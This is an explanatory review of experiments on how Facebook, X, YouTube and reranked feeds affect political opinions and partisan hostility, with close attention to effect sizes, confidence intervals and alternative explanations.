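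Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views (0.11 standard deviations). Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant. Bail and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that any backlash would be stronger among conservatives.

The study also reports a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly, but the 0.12 figure is the one to rely on. The difference comes mostly from how the estimates are calculated, so it is weak evidence that closer reading leads to a stronger backlash. The method takes the average shift in the whole group and attributes it to the people who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance gives a larger number even if the data are the same. The Democrats' estimates grow in the same way,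 from −0.02 to −0.14, and are no closer to significance.

Levy ran a larger and gentler experiment on Facebook in early 2018. After a survey, participants saw buttons for subscribing to up to four news outlets. The liberal set included MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and the conservative set included Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. Levy paid nobody to subscribe, sent no reminders and let Facebook's algorithm select which posts appeared. Of the people offered opposing outlets, 48% accepted at least one. Over the following two weeks, the offer raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79%, from a low base.

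About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a final survey. Those offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of affective polarization than those offered outlets from their own side. The gap between their feeling thermometer ratings of the parties was also 0.58 degrees smaller, or 0.96 degrees smaller among people who subscribed, though the thermometer result was significant only at the looser 10% level. Political opinions did not change.

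The difference between the groups offered opposing and agreeable outlets could in principle mean that agreeable news made people more hostile. Comparisons with the control group, who received no offer, suggest that most of the difference came from opposing news reducing hostility. These comparisons are less reliable, however, because more of the control group finished the study (49%, against 46% in the other groups), and once Levy allowed for this, the effect of opposing news could have been zero.

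The measure on the index that changed most was how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view. Participants did not learn noticeably more facts or come to see the other party as less extreme. Levy interprets this to mean that they came to understand the other side's reasons without being persuaded by them, which would explain why their feelings changed but their opinions did not.

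Levy also estimated that a Facebook feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.94 degrees, while one that matched the mix of news people read outside Facebook would narrow it by only 0.24 to 0.62 degrees. The larger estimate assumes that people would keep using a feed in which they disagreed with half the news. The smaller one better reflects Facebook's own contribution to the gap, since much of the imbalance also exists in the news people get elsewhere.

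### Making recommendations more one-sided

Nyhan and colleagues avoided adding agreeable content, but Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to that in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and altered the recommendations. After each video, participants chose the next from four suggestions. In the balanced version, two suggestions shared the political side of the previous video and two opposed it. In the slanted version, three shared its side and one opposed it. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from either side at random.

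The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and the share of conservative videos that conservatives chose by 12 points. In most comparisons, opinions on the issue, trust in the media and affective polarization did not differ detectably. The two exceptions were both in one of the minimum-wage studies, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

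The two versions differed only modestly, though. A participant chose at most four videos after the first, so a shift of 6 to 12 points is between a quarter and a half of one video. It is not surprising that this rarely changed anyone's opinion.

A fourth study, which was a stronger but less realistic test, examined the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations become steadily more extreme and make viewers' opinions more extreme too. Liu and colleagues assigned people fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or grew more so. Escalation made no detectable difference. Moderates did move towards whichever side they had watched, so the survey could detect persuasion when it happened, and which side people watched mattered more than whether the videos grew more extreme.

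These results come from single sessions, which averaged 23 minutes in the studies with recommendations. The researchers say they can't rule out effects that build over years or are confined to a small, susceptible group. They also mention a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which prompts led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

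### Whether the results conflict

| Experiment | What changed | Chosen or imposed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts of every kind from like-minded friends, pages and groups | Imposed, and participants did not know which feed they had | None detected |
| Bail and colleagues | Added posts from opposing politicians, commentators and organizations | Paid, with the content undisclosed at sign-up | Republicans more conservative, no significant change in Democrats |
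| Levy | Added posts from opposing news outlets | Offered, and easy to ignore | Slightly less hostility, opinions unchanged |
| Liu and colleagues | More videos from one side of a single issue | Recommendations imposed, videos mostly chosen | Mostly none detected |

The sharpest contrast is between the Twitter experiment and Levy's. Bail and colleagues report views on policy, while Levy's positive result concerns feelings towards the parties, and a person could become both more conservative and less hostile. But this difference doesn't fully reconcile the results, because Levy also asked about political opinions, looked specifically for a backlash and found none.

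Levy offers two other explanations. The first is that Levy's participants could choose whether to subscribe to an opposing outlet. A conservative who finds MSNBC infuriating will not subscribe to it, so the opposing news reached mainly people who could tolerate it. The Twitter participants agreed to follow the account before they knew what it would post, and then had a financial reason to keep reading. The second is that a politician attacking your party is likely to be more annoying than a newspaper report. Bail and colleagues note that political elites are more polarized than the public and that an aversion to elites may have strengthened the backlash. Both explanations are plausible, but the two experiments differed in platform, payment, content and source, and neither varied these one at a time.

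The backlash may also have been partly a chance result. It appeared only among Republicans, in a sample of 542. Bail and colleagues say that two later studies failed to replicate similar findings, in which correcting a false belief strengthened it. They also could not identify what caused the backlash, and say Republicans may have been reacting to more politics of any kind, or to hearing more from women and ethnic minorities. Their experiment is a good reason not to assume that opposing views soften people's positions, but it is weak evidence that such views generally harden them.

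Levy's result and the null result from the Meta project are close. Levy found an effect of 0.03 s.d., while Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 0.12 s.d., and their own estimate for affective polarization was within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The remaining difference may come from the content. Most of the extra cross-cutting posts in the Meta experiment were not about politics, whereas Levy's participants got political news from outlets that explain the other side's case.

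None of these experiments tested what happens when a platform adds opposing political posts to everyone's feed. The platform would impose the posts, as Bail and colleagues did, but users could scroll past them, as Levy's participants could. The people most hostile to the other party would probably skip the most posts. On this evidence, the change would probably reduce hostility very slightly among people willing to read the posts and have no effect on most others, with some risk of irritating the rest.

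These experiments also selected content by which side it came from, not by how hostile it was. A friendly post about a school from a neighbour who supports the other party counts as cross-cutting, and so does a senator's attack on the reader's party. The reader's own side also posts plenty of attacks. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, one researcher argued that this explains much of the mixed evidence, because changing a feed's ideological balance often does little, while reducing its animosity has a measurable effect.

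## The case that X's algorithm shifted opinions and switching it off did not undo it

An experiment on X in 2023 found that switching on its ranking algorithm moved users' opinions to the right on several political issues, while switching it off had no detectable effect. This suggests another way to read the Meta experiments, which took ranking, reshares or agreeable posts away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. If a ranker has most of its political effect early, for example by leading people to accounts they keep following, then removing it later may change little, and a null result would not show that it never had an effect.

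### Two experiments in one

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without X's cooperation, since X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed members of its US panel who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid $2.50 to those who kept to it and returned for a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys.

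The study was effectively two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, 580 were randomly assigned to switch to the algorithm and 626 to stay, and comparing the two groups gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 were randomly assigned to switch to the chronological one and 1,918 to stay, which gives the effect of switching it off. However, participants had sorted themselves into the two experiments by the feed they were already using.

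The researchers asked about party identification and feelings towards the parties in both surveys, but about policy priorities and current events only in the second. Their results on priorities and current events are therefore differences between the groups at the end, not measured changes in individuals. Random assignment makes that a fair comparison, and the groups matched on party and other characteristics at the start, but nobody can check whether they also began with the same views on, for example, Ukraine.

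### What changed

The table shows the average answers at the end of the experiment.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

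People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Each estimate has a wide confidence interval; the one for Zelensky runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points.

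To guard against false positives, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If the algorithm had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 4 times in 1,000.

Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction, and the result was not statistically significant. This estimate is more precise because three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment. The interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.06, so it is unlikely that switching the algorithm off moved opinions back to the left by even 0.05 standard deviations.

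Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed party identification or affective polarization, which the researchers combined into a single measure. The estimate for switching on was −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04. This result agrees with the Meta studies. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggested that opinions on current issues may change more easily than political identities, which could take much longer than seven weeks to shift.

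The asymmetry surprised the researchers. "We did not expect the effects to be so clearly one-directional," said Philine Widmer, one of the four, in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026).

### How followed accounts could make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users more posts by conservatives and political activists, some users follow conservative activists they discover this way, and those activists' posts still appear in their feeds after the algorithm is switched off.

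To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model, Llama 3, then classified more than 268,000 posts from each feed by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
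| Conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| News organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm's largest political effect on the feed, by far, was to reduce the amount of news. It increased conservative content only slightly, and participants still saw almost twice as much liberal as conservative content, as one might expect in a sample with 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. It also promoted liberal and conservative activists by similar amounts. The experiment can't separate the effect of more conservative posts from the effect of less news, and seeing less news could plausibly affect opinions about a war and a set of criminal cases.

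After the second survey, 2,387 participants let the researchers look up which accounts they followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on that feed. Conservative activists' share of the accounts followed was also 0.18 standard deviations higher in the group that switched. Switching the algorithm on did not significantly increase following of liberal accounts, even though the algorithm had promoted liberal activists too. Switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

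These accounts then affect even a chronological feed. The extension recorded both feeds whichever one a participant was using, so the researchers could see what people who had switched the algorithm on would find if they returned to the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched, and the share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

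A simplified example shows why this could hide an algorithm's effect. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that post equally often, 5 of which belong to conservative activists. Those activists supply 5% of the user's chronological feed. The user switches to the algorithmic feed and follows 5 more activists it shows. If the user then switches back, activists supply 10 of every 105 posts, or 9.5%. If an experiment starts after users have followed the extra accounts, both groups follow them, so it may find no difference between users who keep the algorithm and users who turn it off.

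The feeds participants saw at the end fit this account. Switching the algorithm on increased posts by conservative activists by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced posts from liberal news outlets by 0.43. Switching it off increased posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and reduced posts by liberal activists, but conservative content did not fall significantly. Switching it off therefore did not fully reverse the effects of switching it on. However, only 599 people supplied recordings of their final feeds, and presumably about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed.

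Gauthier and colleagues argue that turning off Facebook's ranking had no effect on attitudes partly because users kept following accounts the ranking had led them to. They add that this could explain why experiments in which people leave a platform altogether do find political effects, since people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Both explanations are reasonable but untested. Switching off Facebook's ranking would show no effect if its earlier effects had lasted, but also if it had never had any. Facebook users mostly follow friends, pages and groups, and nobody has shown that its ranking led them to political accounts as X's apparently did.

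### How strong the evidence for the mechanism is

Other researchers have also found that X's algorithm promoted right-leaning posts. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology cites a 2022 study, from before Elon Musk bought the company, which found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 X accounts in November 2024 for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. A language model chose which posts the accounts liked and which authors they followed, based on 14 invented political and demographic profiles. The algorithmic feed contained more right-leaning content than the chronological one for both left-leaning and right-leaning profiles. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning content overall, and it showed right-leaning profiles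 less of it than the chronological feed did.

The evidence on following is weaker because the difference between 8.0% and 11.7% comes from groups of only 286 and 270 people. If the second group had followed conservative accounts at the first group's rate, about 22 of its members would have done so. About 32 did, a difference of about ten people. The confidence interval for the 3.7-point increase is therefore wide, running from 0.5 to 7.0 points.

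The increase also looks too small to explain the whole shift in opinion. If 3.7% of people followed their first conservative account and all of them turned against Zelensky as a result, anti-Zelensky sentiment would rise by 3.7 points, half of what the experiment found. The measure doesn't count people who already followed a conservative account and added more. Still, some of the shift probably came from posts by accounts that people did not follow, and most of those posts would disappear from a chronological feed.

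The same arithmetic applies to the chronological feeds. Even if every new follower's feed had gone from no conservative posts to only conservative posts, the average would have risen by just 3.7 points, but the researchers measured a rise of 9.0. People who already followed conservative accounts must have added others, or chance enlarged the estimate, or the people who ran the extension differed from the larger group. The interval for the estimate runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, so the actual increase could have been much smaller.

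The account of lasting effects also combines two claims that the experiment can't separate. The first is that people go on seeing posts from conservative activists after the algorithm is switched off. The second is that people whose opinions have changed keep their new opinions even when they stop seeing those posts. The data on feeds support the first claim. To test the second, researchers would have to remove the new accounts from people's feeds as well as switch off the algorithm.

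### Whether the two results really differ

If an effect is significant in one group but not in another, the two effects may still be the same size, because the second estimate may be noisier. The published figures are enough for a rough test of whether the effects differ.

If switching off exactly reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. The estimates for the combined index, to three decimal places, are +0.124 and +0.017, which add up to 0.141. Their P values imply standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.043 and 0.023. Since the two halves of the experiment involved different people, the standard error of the sum is

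√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049.

The sum is therefore about 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the effects were equal and opposite, a sum at least this far from zero would occur about 4 times in 1,000.

Engagement with X rose by 0.140 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on and fell by 0.055 when they switched it off. The sizes of these effects differ by only about 1.3 standard errors, so the effects could be equal and opposite. The asymmetry is therefore clearer for political opinions than for engagement.

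The test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry in opinions, but it does not identify the cause. The two halves of the experiment differed in both the direction of the switch and the kind of people who made it. No group switched the algorithm on and then off again, so there is no direct evidence that an effect persisted after the algorithm was removed. A follow-up could test for this by taking people who had just switched the algorithm on and randomly assigning half of them to switch it off.

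The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on may also be too large. Gauthier and colleagues chose their sample size based on their budget, without formally calculating how many people they needed. With a standard error of 0.043, the smallest effect they had a good chance of detecting was about 0.12 standard deviations, which is also the effect they found. When a study can only just detect an effect, statistically significant estimates tend to overstate it. The null result for switching the algorithm off comes from a larger sample and is more reliable.

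### Who had chosen the chronological feed

People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, because the algorithmic feed was the default. They were more likely than people on the algorithmic feed to have a college education (63% vs. 56%) and to be white (82% vs. 77%). They were also slightly older, used X more often and were more likely to use it for serious news. They might react more strongly to a change in their feed, for instance because they pay more attention to political posts. If so, the algorithm could have had a larger effect on them than it ever had on everyone else, which could explain the asymmetry even if the algorithm's effects don't last.

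Gauthier and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they weighted participants so that the two halves of the experiment resembled each other on measured characteristics, and the results held. Second, they used those characteristics to predict who would choose the chronological feed. If the asymmetry came from the kind of people who choose it, the algorithm should also have had a different effect on people who merely resembled them, but it did not.

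These checks cannot account for traits the researchers did not measure. The paper mentions autonomy and a desire for control, which could affect both which feed people choose and how they react when paid to use the other one. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, makes the same point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). This is the most serious objection to the claim that the effect lasts. It does not weaken the finding that switching the algorithm on had an effect, because random assignment protects that comparison.

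The first table offers some support for the researchers' view. On all three questions, people who had switched the algorithm on and people who had switched it off both ended up close to those who had used it all along. Only those who stayed on the chronological feed differed. The results would look like this if the algorithm shifted opinions by a certain amount and the shift lasted. But that explanation requires seven weeks of exposure to have about as much effect as years of it, and the table compares people who had chosen different feeds.

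Another difficulty is that many people using the chronological feed in 2023 had probably used the algorithmic one before, since the platform introduced its ranker in 2016. If the ranker's effects last, those people should already have been affected when the experiment began, leaving less for the researchers to find. The experiment may still have found an effect because the ranker promoted different accounts after Musk took over, or because people who dislike the algorithmic feed leave it before they follow anyone new. The published results do not establish whether either explanation is correct.

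### Compliance and dropout

The researchers relied mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they had used. In the second survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The extension recorded the setting directly and showed 89% on their assigned feed, but it covered only participants who chose to run it, and only their use on a desktop computer.

Noncompliance tends to shrink a measured effect, so it is unlikely to explain the effect of switching the algorithm on. It could, however, have hidden a real effect of switching it off if many people assigned to do so kept returning to the algorithm. That is less likely because Gauthier and colleagues found similar results when they included only people whose setting the extension had confirmed.

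People who had to change feeds were also slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7% vs. 20.9%). The researchers recalculated their results under extreme assumptions about who was missing and concluded that dropout did not explain the findings.

### Whose opinions moved

The shift to the right appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably, and one question was a poor test for Democrats because very few of them considered the Trump investigations unacceptable. If the pattern is real, the algorithm moved the two sides further apart on these issues without making them dislike each other more.

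The size of the increase in conservative content does not explain whose opinions changed. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, yet the Republicans and independents were the ones whose opinions changed. The researchers suggest that these users were more receptive to conservative messages, which is plausible. They may also have responded to the kind of conservative post they saw, because the algorithm most strongly promoted activists from a user's own side.

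The result resembles that of the 2017 Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which Republicans moved to the right after receiving posts from liberals. In both experiments, Republicans, or a group including them, became more conservative while Democrats hardly moved, even though the added content was liberal in 2017 and conservative in 2023. One possible reason is that both experiments showed people more political content, which rose from 46.5% to 50.2% of the feed in the 2023 experiment. This explanation is speculative because it rests on only two experiments, both on the same platform.

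### The ranker of 2023

All four academics who commented for Science Media Centre Spain described the study as rigorous. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, disagreed that it reveals a political leaning in the algorithm. In his view, the ranker promotes whatever draws engagement, and in the United States in 2023 that content happened to be more conservative. A similar ranker might shift opinion to the left in a country where left-wing political posts draw the most engagement.

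*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 US users in February 2023, five months before the experiment began. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Stanford University (2026) reports that users engage more with posts they disagree with, so ranking by engagement favours outrage.

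Engagement may not be the whole explanation, because Musk's own account was unusually prominent in the algorithmic feed. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, it appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. News organizations, including the *New York Times* and Fox News, held six of the ten accounts that reached the most people through the chronological feed, but none of the top ten in the algorithmic feed. The study is correlational, so it can't establish why the ranker favoured particular accounts, but its results make a simple preference for conservative views a less likely explanation.

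The ranker and the rest of the platform have also changed since the experiment. Graham and a colleague found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, and that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than progressive ones from then on. Gizmodo reports that Musk now describes the algorithm as "purely" AI-led. We therefore can't use the 2023 estimates to judge how large the effect is today, or even whether it still favours the same side.

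No outside team seems to have published a reanalysis. Gauthier and colleagues released their data, so others can rerun the statistics, but they removed the text of the posts and the lists of followed accounts to protect participants' privacy. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Llama 3 correctly labelled a particular account as a conservative activist, and the proposed mechanism depends on those labels. The researchers did compare the labels with human readers' judgements and with a simpler classifier. The survey results don't depend on the labels.

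## The case that effects depend on what the ranker is told to value

A third reading of the evidence is that most of the experiments on Facebook's and X's ranking made the wrong comparison, because they compared the platform's algorithm with no algorithm. A ranker can sort posts by any quantity that software can estimate, so whether ranking makes people hostile may depend on whether the ranker pushes hostile posts up or down. Piccardi and colleagues argue that experiments with chronological or politically mixed feeds gave inconsistent results because those feeds only indirectly change how much hostile content people see.

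Testing this idea requires a ranker with a different objective. Platforms seldom let outsiders change their rankers, so researchers have used browser extensions to apply their own. The results suggest that a new objective can shift partisan feelings by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, and that the direction depends on what the ranker promotes.

### How a language model reranks a feed

The most direct test is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). In the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, 1,256 X users completed the ten-day experiment. The researchers left the feed unchanged for the first three days and changed it for the other seven.

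X sends a feed to the browser in batches of about 35 posts, 5 of which are advertisements. Once the extension has passed a batch to the researchers' server, a small language model picks out the political posts, which takes about half a second. GPT-3.5, a larger model from OpenAI, then checks each political post for eight attitudes that an earlier study had identified as threats to democracy:

- partisan animosity, meaning dislike of people in the other party
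- support for undemocratic practices, if they help one's own party
- support for violence against the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic candidates on one's own side
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- social distance, meaning reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of facts, meaning scepticism about facts that favour the other side.

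A post scores one point for each attitude it expresses, and the researchers targeted posts that scored four or more ("hostile posts" below). Before the intervention, about 32% of the posts participants saw were political and 10.6% were hostile. Social distance, biased evaluation and partisan animosity were the most common attitudes, and they tended to appear with social distrust. A post with those four attitudes reaches the threshold, so the typical hostile post was probably an angry attack on the other party rather than a call for violence.

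In one experiment, the server moved each hostile post down by its position in the batch times its score times ten, so a post in third place with a score of 5 would drop 150 places. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that "we didn't remove anything" because removal might raise concerns about censorship. But half the participants saw fewer than 94 posts a day, so many would never have scrolled far enough to see that post. Participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group.

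The other experiment added hostile posts. The server took them from the 100 highest-scoring posts that X had shown to other participants with the same political leaning in the previous 24 hours, and inserted them at random positions.

Earlier field experiments mostly selected posts by their source, age or format. A language model lets researchers select posts by what they express, within seconds and on a live feed. The method depends on how well the model recognizes what a post expresses. Piccardi and colleagues report that their model's labels matched those of trained human annotators about as well as the annotators matched one another.

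### Moving hostile posts up and down

The table gives the differences between each treatment group and its own control group. Participants rated their feelings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
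| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The effects on warmth did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Neither treatment affected how calm or excited people felt, and the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, which asked about emotions over the previous week.

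The in-feed figures come from short surveys that the extension inserted among the posts. In the first experiment, the survey appeared just below a hostile post's original position. The control group therefore often answered right after seeing that post, while the treatment group no longer saw it there. The in-feed surveys measure immediate reactions, so the next-day survey is the better guide to whether people's attitudes changed.

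Each of the two results from that later survey is weak on its own. The researchers used a pilot study of 70 people to plan samples that would have a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. But the confidence interval in the first experiment, from 0.15 to 4.06, implies a standard error of about 1 degree, which gave that experiment only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 2 degrees. As with the effect of switching on X's algorithm, an estimate that barely passes the significance threshold is likely to be too large.

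The two results are more convincing together than separately. One experiment moved hostile posts up the feed and the other, with different people, moved them down, and feelings also shifted in opposite directions. The estimates are 4.59 degrees apart, about three standard errors, a gap that would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. This is the best evidence that a ranker's effect depends on its objective, because the platform, period and method were the same and only the treatment of hostile posts differed.

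The sizes of these effects are harder to explain, because a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% reduction. At the average of 158 posts a day, the increase added roughly 4 hostile posts and the reduction removed roughly 15. Each added post may have had more effect because the added posts came from the most hostile ones available. The estimates are also uncertain enough that the true effects may differ in size.

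In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation and biased evaluation of facts were the attitudes that predicted colder feelings towards the other party. Support for violence and for undemocratic practices did not clearly predict them. If this holds up, ordinary partisan contempt matters more than extremism, at least partly because there is more of it.

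The evidence that the change would do a platform little harm is weaker. The 2024 preprint reports no significant effects on engagement, but participants shown fewer hostile posts liked and reshared at lower rates than their control group, and those shown more did so at higher rates. Participants shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in their control group. Those shown more reshared 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in theirs. A few heavy resharers could have produced these gaps by chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real doubling, which would matter to a platform.

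The experiment also can't show whether the warmer feelings last, and its results may not hold on other platforms. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* quotes a commentary published with the paper, in which Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker wrote, "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok." A larger experiment by Stray and colleagues ran longer and covered three platforms.

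### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues held a competition in which researchers proposed new ranking algorithms and a panel of academics judged them. The team tested three of the entries and two rankers of its own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five to each treated participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time, while a control group kept the platforms' own ranking. The control group's posts also passed through the researchers' server, and every feed had the same half-second delay, so participants could not tell from loading speed whether their feed had been reranked.

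| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals take positions associated with conservatives, or the reverse |
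| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed |

Researchers in the field call content "bridging" if it appeals to people on both sides of a divide. The first two rankers used scores from Perspective, a tool that Google's Jigsaw unit originally built to detect toxic comments. Jigsaw also helped pay for those two arms.

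A ranker's stated objective can differ from what its software measures. Perspective included a score for nuance, which the researchers dropped after finding that it mostly measured the length of a comment. A platform that kept the score would have promoted long comments while believing it was promoting thoughtful ones. The researchers also dropped Perspective's scores for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language, because these wrongly flagged too many constructive posts.

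Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization, and the fifth, Add News, was designed to increase knowledge. The researchers compared the change in each group's answers over the study with the change in the control group's. Averaged over all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combined thermometer ratings with questions about having friends in each party. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees.

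Part of the 1.5-degree reduction in polarization came from people becoming cooler towards their own party, so the average warming towards the other party was smaller than 1.5 degrees. It was also smaller than the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, although Stray and colleagues describe the two results as similar. Whether a person who likes both parties less is better off depends on why depolarization is worth pursuing.

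Only two rankers had significant effects individually. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations, and "Add News" reduced it by 0.044. Treated participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy between groups, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much the other side supports it. News knowledge didn't improve either, even among people whose feeds the software had filled with news.

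Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064) accounted for most of this. Both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that these may have displaced posts people valued, or that the news itself was unpleasant. Add News had the largest estimated decline in experience, but also the largest estimated reduction in polarization. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker, which only reordered posts, reduced polarization by about as much as Add News with no significant loss in experience.

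The rankers reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased it on X by 19 seconds. The researchers take the X result as evidence that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best available for its business, so some changes could help both society and the company. The paper's title says that the rankers reduced polarization "without sacrificing engagement", which fits X better than the other two platforms. The extension recorded time only in the browser, so some of these differences may reflect people switching to or from their phones.

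### How strong the pooled result is

Averaging five unlike rankers is the most debatable choice in the analysis. The average is a broad measure of whether researchers who set out to design a less polarizing ranker can do so. It isn't the effect of any one ranker that a platform could adopt, and a different set of rankers would have given a different average. If two rankers each reduced polarization by about 0.043 standard deviations and the average reduction across all five was 0.027, the other three averaged only about 0.016.

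Pooling was reasonable because the researchers committed to it before seeing the data and it gives a more precise estimate than any single arm could. They also point out that all five rankers' estimates were in the same direction, which suggests that many kinds of change might work. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five estimates use the same control group. If the control group becomes a little more polarized by chance, all five rankers look better. With a control group twice the size of each treatment group, all five estimates would favour the rankers about one time in nine even if none had any effect.

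The pooled estimate is also close to the limit of what the study could detect. The paper reports it as significant at the 5% level, and the results for experience and time on X as significant at the 1% level. If the pooled estimate's P value lies between those thresholds, its confidence interval includes reductions smaller than 0.01 standard deviations. The estimates for the two successful rankers are even less certain. If they also passed only the 5% threshold, the smallest effect the study had a good chance of detecting in one arm was around 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations. Both estimates are smaller than that, so they may be overstated.

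Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes and found significant pooled effects on three: polarization, experience and time. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, three or more significant results would occur only about 1% of the time, so the rankers almost certainly had some effect. But the polarization result would not be significant under the strictest correction for ten tests, which requires a P value below 0.005. In its favour, polarization was the main target of four of the rankers, so the researchers did not single it out after seeing the results. The preregistration did not say exactly how to combine the polarization questions, but the researchers followed a standard method.

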